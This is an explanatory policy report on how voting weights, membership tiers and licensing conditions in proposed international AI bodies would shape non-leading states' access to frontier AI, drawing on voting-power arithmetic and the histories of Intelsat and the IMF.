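# How votes, membership tiers and licences in international AI bodies affect access to frontier AI for non-leading states

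## How votes, tiers and licences decide who gets access

International AI bodies are organisations in which governments jointly develop, regulate or distribute artificial intelligence. A few already exist, and researchers and officials have proposed many more, including consortia that would build the most advanced models, agencies that would inspect data centres, and clubs whose members would get chips on easier terms. Many would treat states unequally, for example by giving more votes to those that pay more, offering founders better terms than latecomers, or sharing technology only with governments that accept certain conditions. These rules matter most to countries that cannot build the technology themselves and must get it from others.

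A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A non-leading state hosts no developer of frontier systems, which at present describes nearly every state except the United States and China. Some non-leading states have enough money, talent, industry or diplomatic weight to bargain over access, and these are usually called middle powers.

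### What access can mean

A state can have access to AI in at least six senses. It can buy chips and put them in its own data centres. It can rent compute from a cloud company that keeps the chips. It can use a model through a chat application or an API (a connection through which software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers). It can hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and then run or modify the model without asking the developer. It can receive part of the profits. And it can have a say in whether a new model is released, when, in what form and to whom.

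*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts most ways of sharing AI's benefits by stage of production. Governments or companies could share the resources that go into AI (compute, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), the finished systems, or the money AI generates. Near the end, the paper adds "sharing governance", meaning giving poorer countries a part in the decisions.

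For a non-leading state, it may be more useful to compare forms of access by how easily someone else can take them back. Rented compute is the least secure. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud services that a supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw them as needed, but this is a drawback for the recipient. Access through an interface has the same weakness. Model weights are the hardest to take back, since nobody can practically recall a model once copies have spread, which is also why developers and security officials worry about releasing them. Chips fall in between because the buyer keeps them, but they age, and future designs might include built-in controls on their use. Money is the most flexible, but it depends on a promise. Under one scheme, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Foreign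 aid is a discouraging precedent, since only five of 31 OECD donor countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

Formal access can also bring little practical benefit. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and compute is of limited use without people who know how to train models on it. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries.

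Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing in the debate over access to AI: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to develop and regulate technology as it sees fit), and the geopolitical interests of leading states. The geopolitical motive explains most of the conditions attached to sharing. A leading state can offer chips or models in return for help with export controls, adherence to safety rules or diplomatic support.

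They also list five things that could go wrong. Sharing may be redundant, because the market spreads the benefits anyway, or intractable, because it requires governments and firms to act against their own incentives. It may spread dangerous capabilities. Rivalry between the leading states may limit it to whatever they do not mind giving away. And it may become a means of coercion in two ways. A leading state could restrict a technology that trade would otherwise have spread, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could supply a model generously, wait until hospitals and ministries in the receiving country rely on it, and then threaten to switch it off. The first form of coercion makes it harder to measure what a body gives its members, since some of the "benefit" may be the return of something they could previously buy.

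### Where the compute and the developers are

The most widely circulated figure gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper based on a database of large AI computing clusters. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the data, dates the shares to May 2025 and says they measure the performance of clusters of GPUs, the main type of AI chip. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) repeats the figure with its date. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, credits Epoch and the Federal Reserve and labels the shares "2025-26 estimates", which makes the data seem more recent than they are.

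The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Chinese data cover only verified systems, so they are a lower bound. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also warns that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer estimate, uses customs and production records and reaches a similar result. It puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves around 18% for everyone else, compared with roughly 10% in the count of clusters. The American share also seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter and so a second-hand source, uses the same Epoch data to put it at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's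 median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute.

Ownership figures for AI compute resemble the location figures but measure something different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. All five are American, so a government that rents compute will often be dealing with one of them, wherever the data centre is. Ownership figures also do not show who uses the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on.

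The claim that the United States has 45% of data-centre capacity is also doubtful. Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, reports it alongside a 0.6% share for Africa and credits the Africa Data Centres Association and the World Economic Forum. But *US AI imports surge, report finds*, an Insurance Business summary of research by the insurer Allianz Trade, gives 45% as the American share of the number of data centres, with 5,427 in the country. *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, La Nación's account of Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, also gives the 5,427 figure, and lists 529 for Germany and only 449 for China. Since this count puts China behind Germany, it is probably a count of buildings regardless of their capacity, which makes it a poor measure of AI resources.

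Developers cluster in the same two countries. La Nación, citing the Stanford index, reports that the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and the two countries' lead is larger when measured by training compute. Using Epoch's database of notable models, the commentator Dror Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

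### Votes, tiers and conditions

An international body can build inequality into its rules through voting weights, membership tiers and licensing conditions. A member's voting weight is its share of the body's votes. In the UN General Assembly every state has one vote, while the World Bank gives more votes to members that hold more of its capital. A membership tier is a class of members or outsiders with its own rights, such as founding members, later members, observers or non-members in good standing. Non-members in good standing follow the body's rules and receive some of its benefits in return. A licensing condition is something a state or buyer must do or accept before it may receive chips, models or remote access to them. For example, it might have to secure its data centres in a certain way or promise not to resell.

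Votes, tiers and licences affect access through five kinds of decision. Admission decisions determine who joins and at which tier. Release decisions determine whether a model is released, and whether users get an interface or the weights. Price decisions cover fees, discounts and the division of profits. Allocation decisions determine who has to wait when compute is scarce. Amendments can change the rules for all of these, including the voting rules. A body may use a different decision threshold (the share of votes needed to pass a decision) for each kind. A state that only wants cheap use of a good model has reason to care a lot about price and very little about the admission of observers.

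How a body combines votes, membership tiers and licences depends on its purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of institution, and later proposals often resemble one of them. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, would bring together researchers, compute and AI models for safety research. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them.

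The Collaborative's purpose is to provide access. Ho and colleagues imagine a partnership of governments and companies that would mostly buy what it distributes from existing developers, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. It could set fairer prices and pay for models that suit languages and places the market neglects. They also suggest using membership and technology as incentives for states to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. They consider making participation in such a regime a precondition for joining, and excluding states likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways. In this design, the membership tier would be almost the same as the licensing condition.

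They have doubts about it because the obstacles that keep poor societies from benefiting are more basic than lack of access, and because it may be impossible to distribute powerful general-purpose systems widely without also spreading dangerous ones.

The Governance Organization could make access to chips or models conditional on taking part. Its members could also refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, just as states close their airspace to flights from countries not certified by the International Civil Aviation Organization. A state that stayed out might then lose customers as well as supplies.

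### Voting weight and voting power

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a body has three members, A, B and C, with 52, 24 and 24 votes. (One proposal for an AI consortium would give the United States 52%.) If a decision needs more than half of the votes, A decides alone, and B and C cannot affect the outcome. If it needs two thirds, A must get either B or C to agree.

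Voting power is how often a member's vote can change the result, and the Banzhaf index is a common way to measure it. A coalition is any set of members that might vote yes, and it wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The member's index is the number of times it is critical across all possible coalitions, divided by the sum of those counts for all members.

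At a two-thirds threshold, three coalitions win: A with B (76 votes), A with C (76) and all three (100). B and C together have only 48 votes and lose. Both members are critical in each winning pair. When all three vote yes, only A is critical, because either B or C could leave and 76 votes would remain. A is therefore critical three times out of five, or 60%, and B and C are critical once each, or 20%.

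| Threshold | Winning coalitions | Times critical (A, B, C) | Banzhaf index (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one half | A; A+B; A+C; A+B+C | 4, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Two thirds | A+B; A+C; A+B+C | 3, 1, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 85% | A+B+C | 1, 1, 1 | 33.3% each |

In the bottom row, where the threshold is 85%, the three members are equal in the sense that any of them can block a proposal. But as the threshold rises, the number of voting combinations that pass a proposal falls from four to three to one, out of eight. At the highest threshold, B mostly gains the power to block decisions. Whether that helps B depends on what happens when no decision passes. If the body releases models to every member unless it votes to suspend one, a veto protects B's access. If every release needs a vote, B can keep the model from the others but still may not get it.

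Smaller members can also gain power by voting together. If B and C always do so, the body in effect has two players, with 52 and 48 votes. At a two-thirds threshold, neither can pass anything without the other, so each has an index of 50%. B and C had a combined 40% when they voted separately. At a threshold of one half, the pact gains them nothing.

The index unrealistically treats every coalition as equally likely. If B depends on A for its defence, B and C may never form a coalition against A. The index also measures only power inside the body. A member that owns the chips can refuse to ship them whatever the vote, unless the charter binds it and someone can enforce the charter.

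### How an unequal arrangement lasts

Lock-in occurs when an unequal arrangement persists because those it favours can block changes to it. If an amendment needs a share *q* of the votes, any member or group with a blocking share, meaning more than 1 − *q* of the votes, can stop it. A blocking share is more than one third under a two-thirds threshold, and more than 15% under the 85% threshold that the International Monetary Fund uses for its most important changes.

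In the three-member body, A can therefore block every amendment at either threshold. B's 24 votes are enough to block an amendment alone at 85% but not at two thirds, so a high threshold can also entrench privileges that a mid-sized member gained in the founding negotiations.

New members could in principle dilute A's share. Under a two-thirds threshold, A keeps its veto until the total reaches 156 votes, so newcomers would have to bring 56 votes to end it. Under an 85% threshold, they would have to bring 247, more than twice the original total. If admission needs the same majority as an amendment, A can keep them out.

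A blocking share produces lock-in only if the member holding it can keep it. A charter that recalculates votes every year from contributions or use can shrink the largest member's share without its consent, but if every revision requires a vote, that member can block the change. Discontented members may leave or found a rival body, and the threat of doing so might bring concessions. That threat is weaker in AI than in many fields, because the rival would probably need chips from the same suppliers.

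### The argument over weighted votes

The main argument for unequal votes is that powerful states may not join without them. A state that supplies most of the money, chips or models can usually do without the body, and it has little reason to let a majority of non-contributors decide where its technology goes. Powerful states accept equal votes in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are mostly recommendations. Ho and colleagues add that where risks are urgent, a small group of frontier states or like-minded governments may have to act before a broad membership could agree. A body that distributed dangerous capabilities by a simple majority vote of all states would also raise security concerns, and not only among the leading states.

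But excluded states would live under rules they cannot change. Dennis and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for the sake of general security, but their inequality with the nuclear states endured and grew more contentious. They also cite a 2024 UN count of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 members, with 9% of the world's population, belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. Rules made in such groups tend to overlook the needs of the countries left out. Ho and colleagues see the appeal of small clubs but concede that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

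How much a non-leading state loses by accepting an unequal vote depends on what it could get without an international body. If it can already rent chips and use good models on ordinary commercial terms, it gives something up by accepting rules that others wrote. But a state that the leaders would otherwise cut off may benefit from a body in which its votes have no effect, for as long as the supply lasts.

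## Intelsat: votes by use in the satellite consortium, 1964 to 2001

Many poorer countries accepted roughly that bargain when they joined Intelsat, the consortium that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. They had few votes but could use the satellites at the same rates as everyone else. Intelsat operated under interim rules from 1964 and a permanent treaty from 1973, and governments privatised it in 2001. Over that period the American stake fell from 61% to less than 20%, so Intelsat is also a useful test of whether unequal votes have to last.

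### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the satellites alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by the research group Forethought, describes a large American lead in technology and money. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares to the public, and ordered the first satellite before any other country signed on. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that they lacked the technology.

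The American motives were mostly political. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global satellite system. The satellites would also carry American culture to developing countries and help keep them from becoming communist.

Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have owned a satellite monopoly. It planned to use medium orbits, in which satellites move across the sky, so the system would have needed more satellites and expensive ground stations. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve anything but the busy routes between rich countries. American officials pushed instead for geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The armed forces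 wanted them too, because the stations could be portable. Poorer countries took no part in this choice, but it probably did more for them than any vote they later had.

Developing countries took no part in the negotiations either. Within a month of the 1962 law, the American government had decided to leave out both them and the UN. It feared that the Soviet Union would use UN talks to cause delay. It also wanted weighted votes, whereas it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. It thought the real opposition would come from European governments that wanted to protect their cable and radio networks, and that developing countries would be easy to persuade later. When the Europeans decided to negotiate as a bloc, the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

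The United States needed other countries' votes to get radio frequencies from an international body where each country had one vote. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let American companies build them. This gave the other countries a little leverage, but not enough to change the basic terms of the deal.

### The interim rules of 1964

HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's edition of the first treaty, has an annex with a quota for each of the 19 prospective founders. The quota set a member's share of costs and ownership and its number of votes. According to Forethought, negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 km, which raised the American total because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto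 Rico.

The annex gives the United States 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought's figure for the United States is 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits. The slip matters because of a limit on newcomers. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The lowest the United States could go was therefore 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6%, which is still a majority. From 60.1% it would have ended at 49.9%, without one. (Forethought puts the floor at 50.5%, which is nearly right but does not follow from its own starting figure.)

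If the newcomers had reached their limit, they would together have had about as many votes as Britain, France and West Germany combined. Developing countries joined anyway, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen by the end of 1965.

An interim committee governed the system, with COMSAT representing the United States. Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could win alone, provided that members with another 8.5 votes attended to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the rate that users paid and the financial terms for new members. The other founders could not pass any of these without the United States, since they had 39 votes and would have needed 73.5.

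If the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 for choosing the satellites of the first global system and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. It stayed at 12.5 for user charges and the terms of admission.

The negotiators chose these numbers because of how the quotas were divided. The 15 European founders had 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. If the Europeans all voted no, the United States could not reach the 12.5 margin. After 60 days, it could get the satellites built without Europe, but only if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed. Japan, with 2% of the votes, could then have stopped an American plan by siding with Europe.

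Newcomers weakened the European bloc. Once they had about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could in principle reach the 12.5 margin with their support and that of Canada, Australia and Japan, even if every European country objected. This gave small members some value as allies, although a member needed a quota of 1.5%, alone or in a group, to have a seat on the committee. Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously, so these coalitions remained mostly hypothetical, but members presumably compromised knowing who would win a vote.

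A country could reach the satellites only through an earth station (a ground station with an antenna) that the committee had approved. General standards for earth stations were on the list of fourteen decisions that needed the 12.5 margin, but approval of a particular station was not, so COMSAT had enough votes to refuse one by itself. The main protection against this was in the rest of the treaty, which committed members to non-discriminatory access and required the committee to consider technical factors.

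Members' rights to technology had a similar gap. The contract rules in the HMSO text let members use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for equipment in Intelsat's own system, and the rules excluded rockets. In 1965 an American presidential directive banned launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. A dissatisfied European government could therefore learn to build a satellite long before it could put one into orbit without a superpower's help.

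### What the 1973 treaty changed

Countries signed the permanent treaty in 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the text.

| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent treaty, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's votes | 61.0% at the start, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
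| What changes a member's share | Mainly other members joining or leaving | A yearly measurement of use |
| Passing an important decision | The United States plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some decisions after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT on contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Bodies with equal votes | None | An assembly of governments and a meeting of investors |
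| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Possible after consultation |

A Board of Governors replaced the interim committee. Most governors represented one large investor or a group of smaller ones, but a group of at least five small members from the same region could also have a seat, however little they had invested. The board could have up to five such seats, alongside about 20 ordinary ones.

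With 40% of the vote, the maximum allowed, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, because the other members together had only 60%. But the Board could also act if all but three governors agreed, however small their share of the vote, so the United States now needed three other governors to help it block a decision. To pass one, it needed three other governors and another 26.7 percentage points of the vote, roughly twice the old margin.

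The cap also favoured small members, because the Board divided any votes above 40% equally among the other governors. If the largest member were entitled to 50% and there were 20 other governors, each would gain half a percentage point. That would increase the votes of a governor with 1% by half, but those of a governor with 10% by only a twentieth.

In the long run the yearly measurement may have mattered more than the cap. The 1964 quotas rested on forecasts, and nothing in the interim rules adjusted them when the forecasts proved wrong. After 1973 a member whose traffic grew had to buy a larger share, and the others sold. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a record from the negotiations, gives the example of a member with a 3% quota and 4% of the use, which buys another 1%. By 1996 COMSAT's share had fallen to 19%, according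 to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That was still the largest of any member, but the cap no longer affected it.

The two bodies with equal votes had more limited powers. In the Assembly of Parties, each government had one vote, and important decisions needed two-thirds. The Assembly confirmed the head of the organisation and voted on treaty amendments, but on general policy it mostly made recommendations. The investors, usually national telephone companies or ministries, met in the Meeting of Signatories. Each had one vote there under the United Nations text, although Forethought describes the votes as weighted by use. The Meeting set general rules for approving earth stations, allotting capacity and setting charges, but only on the Board's recommendation, and the Board set the actual rates.

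Small states had a stronger position on amendments. An amendment approved by the Assembly took effect once it was ratified either by two-thirds of the member states, if they held two-thirds of the investment, or by 85% of the member states, whatever their investment. The 85% threshold counted countries rather than investment shares, so the United States could not block an amendment alone, although a high threshold usually protects the largest member.

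Members could also set up separate satellite systems. A member planning one for international traffic had to consult the Assembly, which had six months to say whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat and whether it would cause significant economic harm. Its finding was only a recommendation. For European governments that wanted a regional system, this right probably mattered at least as much as extra votes, especially once they had their own rocket.

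### What poorer members paid and received

Small members had to invest only a modest amount. The operating agreement, which the Government of Malta has published with the treaty, set each member's share of the investment by its share of the use, with a minimum of 0.05%. Intelsat's capital could not at first exceed $500 million without further approval, so the minimum share came to about $250,000. Members earned a return on this money at a rate close to the cost of borrowing on world markets.

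Users paid charges that covered running costs, repayment of the investment and the return on capital. A member with 1% of the use paid about 1% of the charges and received 1% of the repayments and returns. Over time, it got back most of what it paid towards capital and was left with its share of the running costs. A member that barely used the satellites could receive more than it paid.

The treaty also required Intelsat to charge all applicants the same rate for a given type of use. Countries outside Intelsat could connect on terms that the Board set under the same rule. They did not earn the return on capital that members received, but they paid no more for a circuit. Access to the service therefore depended very little on votes, or even on membership.

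Votes and access were more closely connected when capacity was short. Under the 1964 rules, the committee had to try to meet every request but give due consideration to members' quotas, which favoured the big investors. After 1973 the Meeting of Signatories, where small members had equal votes, could write the rules for allotting capacity. Under another provision, less generous to small members, using Intelsat for ordinary domestic calls raised the amount a country had to invest but gave it no additional votes on the Board.

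Intelsat's equal rates did not guarantee equal prices for callers, because it sold capacity wholesale and each country had to arrange its own earth station or share one. The GAO noted that the investors were typically government agencies or national monopolies, which usually controlled or influenced access in their own countries. They were also Intelsat's main customers, and the OECD put their share of its use at more than 90%. A monopoly of this kind could add whatever margin its government allowed, and no one in a poor country could use a vote in Intelsat to lower their own telephone ministry's margin. COMSAT added such a margin in the United States. *Alpha Lyracom Intelsat and Comsat* (1991) lists a monthly charge for a voice circuit of $390 from Intelsat and $610 from COMSAT, a markup of 56%.

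### Privatisation in 2001

Competition reached Intelsat in stages. Countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional systems in the 1980s, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable followed in 1988, and in the 1990s cables took over most calls between fixed points.

Intelsat had to cut its prices to keep its customers in rich countries. The equal-rate rule meant it had to cut them in developing countries too, where Forethought thinks prices would otherwise have been much higher. Poorer users therefore benefited from competition even though there was hardly any on their own routes. But the rule also put Intelsat at a disadvantage, because a competitor could choose to serve only the busy routes, while Intelsat had to serve everyone and could not make up its losses by charging more where it had no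 rival.

By then the political reason for the system had also disappeared. The United States had paid attention to telephone service in developing countries because of the Cold War. After the Cold War ended, American politicians mostly saw Intelsat as a company with unfair privileges. A US Senate report argued that in a mature market no single competitor should have the advantages of an intergovernmental structure, including its legal immunities.

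Forethought attributes the privatisation largely to the loss of support among developed countries. The poorer members had enough votes in the Assembly to block a treaty amendment, which took a little over a third. But they could not make the rich countries send their traffic through Intelsat, and without that traffic there would have been little money to fund the equal-rate rule.

The treaty organisation survived as ITSO, with the smaller task of supervising the private company's commitments to global coverage and to the countries that depended on it most. Poorer countries had exchanged a treaty right to equal rates for commitments by a commercial company. Forethought's history does not show whether they ended up paying more than they would have under the old rule, because it concentrates on the early years and gives no prices from after 2001.

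### Interim agreements as a remedy for lock-in

The 1973 treaty is good evidence that an unequal arrangement can change even when the dominant member has a veto. It could enter into force only with the approval of two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States alone held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the treaty.

The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. It also said the new system would be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union and would let every party contribute to general policy. But it set no penalty for delay. The members aimed to have a new treaty by January 1970 but took until February 1973, and the old rules stayed in force until then. A deadline is a fairly weak remedy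 if the leader's terms stay in place after it passes, and here the United States would have kept its majority if the talks had failed.

What made it work, I think the evidence suggests, was that everyone expected the American lead to shrink.

The Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 because they counted on a stronger position later. The American negotiators expected to get early control in exchange for promises about the permanent treaty, and Forethought reports that they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, above all the type of satellite. By 1971 the system already covered the world, so the votes they gave up mattered less to them. The terms were also interim because, according to COMSAT's newsletter, COMSAT News (1969), the technology was developing too fast for anyone to foresee all the relevant factors.

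A leader that expects its lead to grow would have reason to prefer a short agreement, or none until later, while the weaker members would do better to fix the terms permanently at the start. Suppose that votes follow bargaining strength at the time of each negotiation. If the leader's strength will fall from 60% to 40%, an interim agreement gives it 60% of the votes now and 40% after a review, so the weaker members gain by waiting. If its strength will rise from 60% to 80%, it can use the same review to ask for more votes.

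Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence over AI if its dominance is increasing. The American share of newly supplied AI compute does seem to be rising, so the worry is not just theoretical. Weaker states also have to be careful about terms that a growing leader might gladly accept, such as an interim agreement with a promise to renegotiate.

Weaker states would need protections that do not depend on their future strength. One is a permanent cap like the 40% limit, which matters particularly where votes depend on use, because a leader whose use keeps growing would otherwise gain votes every year. Weaker states could also ask for interim terms that expire, or that turn into equal votes if the members miss the deadline. A guarantee of equal prices would help even members with hardly any votes, as it did in Intelsat. But a leader that expects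 to grow has less reason to agree to these protections, and it can still leave later if it would lose little by doing so.

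## The International Monetary Fund: one quota for votes and borrowing

Intelsat remeasured each member's share every year, so American votes fell as other countries used the satellites more. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are short of foreign currency, members have to agree on each change of shares, and the United States has enough votes to block one.

Each of the Fund's 191 members has a quota, a sum of money that serves four purposes listed in the *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, a short statement on reform (IMF, 2026). The quota sets how much the member must pay in and most of its votes, and it guides how much the member can borrow. It also determines the member's share whenever the Fund issues special drawing rights (SDRs), reserve assets that governments can exchange for major currencies such as the dollar and euro. The Fund also keeps its accounts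 in SDRs, each worth about $1.34 in late 2023.

A quota costs a member less than it appears to, because the member pays up to a quarter of it in SDRs or major currencies (Beijing Review, 2010) and can pay the rest in its own currency.

### How the Fund sets quotas and votes

A formula agreed in 2008 gives each member a calculated share:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

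Each variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of output at market exchange rates (60%) and output adjusted for local prices (40%). Openness measures how much a country pays to and receives from abroad, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly favours small members. If one country's weighted total is 160 times another's, its calculated share is only about 124 times as large. The Fund then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

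But the formula only guides negotiators, and actual quotas can stay far from its results for decades. The consent tables in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) list Japan with 6.47% of quotas and China with 6.40%, although China's economy is about four times the size of Japan's at market exchange rates. Belgium has a larger quota than Indonesia, despite having a smaller economy.

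Each member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal number of basic votes. Basic votes began as 250 per member and did not grow with quotas, so their share of the total fell from about 11% in the 1940s to about 2%. A 2008 IMF reform proposal fixed them as a constant share of the total, now about 5.5%, or some 1,450 votes per member. The smallest members get nearly all their votes this way. The Marshall Islands, for example, gets around 50 votes from its quota.

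Basic votes add little to a small state's power. Most members also share a seat with other countries on the Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, and their director must cast all the group's votes as a block.

### Three members compared

In 2023 the Fund raised its normal borrowing limits to 200% of quota in any year and 600% in total, and it later extended the increase. The table applies those limits to the United States, to Brazil as a middle power, and to Ethiopia as a low-income state. Ethiopia's figures come from *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase* (Yaregal, 2026), which cites the Fund's records.

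| | United States | Brazil | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota (SDR billion) | 83.0 | 11.0 | 0.30 |
| Share of quotas | 17.4% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Share of votes | 16.5% | 2.2% | 0.09% |
| Normal limit in one year (SDR billion) | 166 | 22 | 0.60 |
| Normal limit in total (SDR billion) | 498 | 66 | 1.80 |

The American borrowing limit is larger than the Fund's total quotas of SDR 476 billion. This causes little concern because the United States, which has the largest right to borrow, is among the members least likely to use it and last drew on the Fund in 1978.

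The limit matters for Ethiopia, whose four-year programme, approved by the Fund in 2024, is worth SDR 2.56 billion, or 850% of its quota. But the Fund can exceed its normal limits if a country meets additional criteria, and in 2010 it lent Greece more than 3,200% of its quota. A member's quota therefore determines how much it can expect to borrow without meeting those criteria. Above that, the amount depends on the judgement of the staff and the Board, and so on who has influence over them.

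### The 2021 allocation of special drawing rights

The Fund has far less discretion when it issues SDRs, because it must distribute a general allocation in proportion to quotas. In August 2021, during the pandemic, it issued SDR 456.5 billion, worth about $650 billion. Low-income countries received about $21 billion of this, or 3%. The United States received about $113 billion, although it did not need reserves.

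Low-income countries still gained, since they got the reserves without conditions or loan negotiations. Richer members later pledged to pass on about $100 billion of their own SDRs. That was several times what the poorest countries had received directly, but it depended on each donor's consent and came mostly as loans through IMF trusts.

US law probably determined the size of the whole 2021 allocation, and so how much other members received. An allocation needs 85% of the votes, so it cannot pass without the United States. The US Treasury can vote for one without asking Congress only if the United States receives no more than its quota, and the 2021 allocation came to about 96% of quotas.

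### The American veto

The 85% threshold applies to the Fund's most important decisions, including changes to quotas. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, so the other 190 members cannot reach the threshold without it. Amendments to the Fund's founding treaty also need the approval of three-fifths of the members, according to a 2008 IMF article on the reforms. Small states could use this second requirement to block an amendment, but not to overcome an American veto.

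No other country can block these decisions alone, but groups can. The original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have 14.8% of quotas and about 14.2% of the votes, just short of a veto. With Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined later, they have almost 17% of the votes. The enlarged group could therefore stop a quota increase if all ten voted together, though it would be hard to get India and China to agree.

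To dilute the American vote enough to end its veto, the other members would have to add around SDR 48 billion to their quotas, only a tenth of the present total, while the United States added nothing. But the increase would need 85% of the votes, so the United States could block it through the lock-in described earlier.

### Reform since 2010

The US veto has delayed even reforms that left it intact. In December 2010 the Board of Governors, on which every member has a representative, agreed to double quotas, move about six percentage points of quota share to under-represented countries and have members elect every Executive Board director. The US share of votes would fall only from 16.7% to 16.5%. The US Congress took until December 2015 to approve the package. The amendment on the Executive Board entered into force on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF, and members could then pay for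 their larger quotas. The next quota review, the fifteenth, ended in 2020 without an increase.

The sixteenth review would raise every quota by 50%, which leaves each member's share unchanged. Brazil supports the increase but also wants votes redistributed, and *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that the larger powers are unwilling to give up voting share. TRENDS MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat* reports that sub-Saharan Africa gained a third seat on the Executive Board in the same negotiations. A new seat gives a region another voice in discussions and more staff, even though its votes stay the same.

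Governors with 92.86% of the votes approved the quota increase in December 2023 (IMF, 2023). That left at most 7.14% for opponents and abstainers, which is less than the US share, so the United States must have voted in favour. But members with 85% of quotas must then consent individually, and the United States needs approval from Congress to do so.

Members holding 36.65% of quotas had consented to the increase by October 2024, 70.22% by April 2025 and 72.78% by October 2025. The 132 members that had consented by then included China, India, Brazil and most of Europe. Even if every remaining member except the United States had consented, the total would have reached only about 82.6%. Congress could therefore stop the increase by not acting, even if no American official opposed it.

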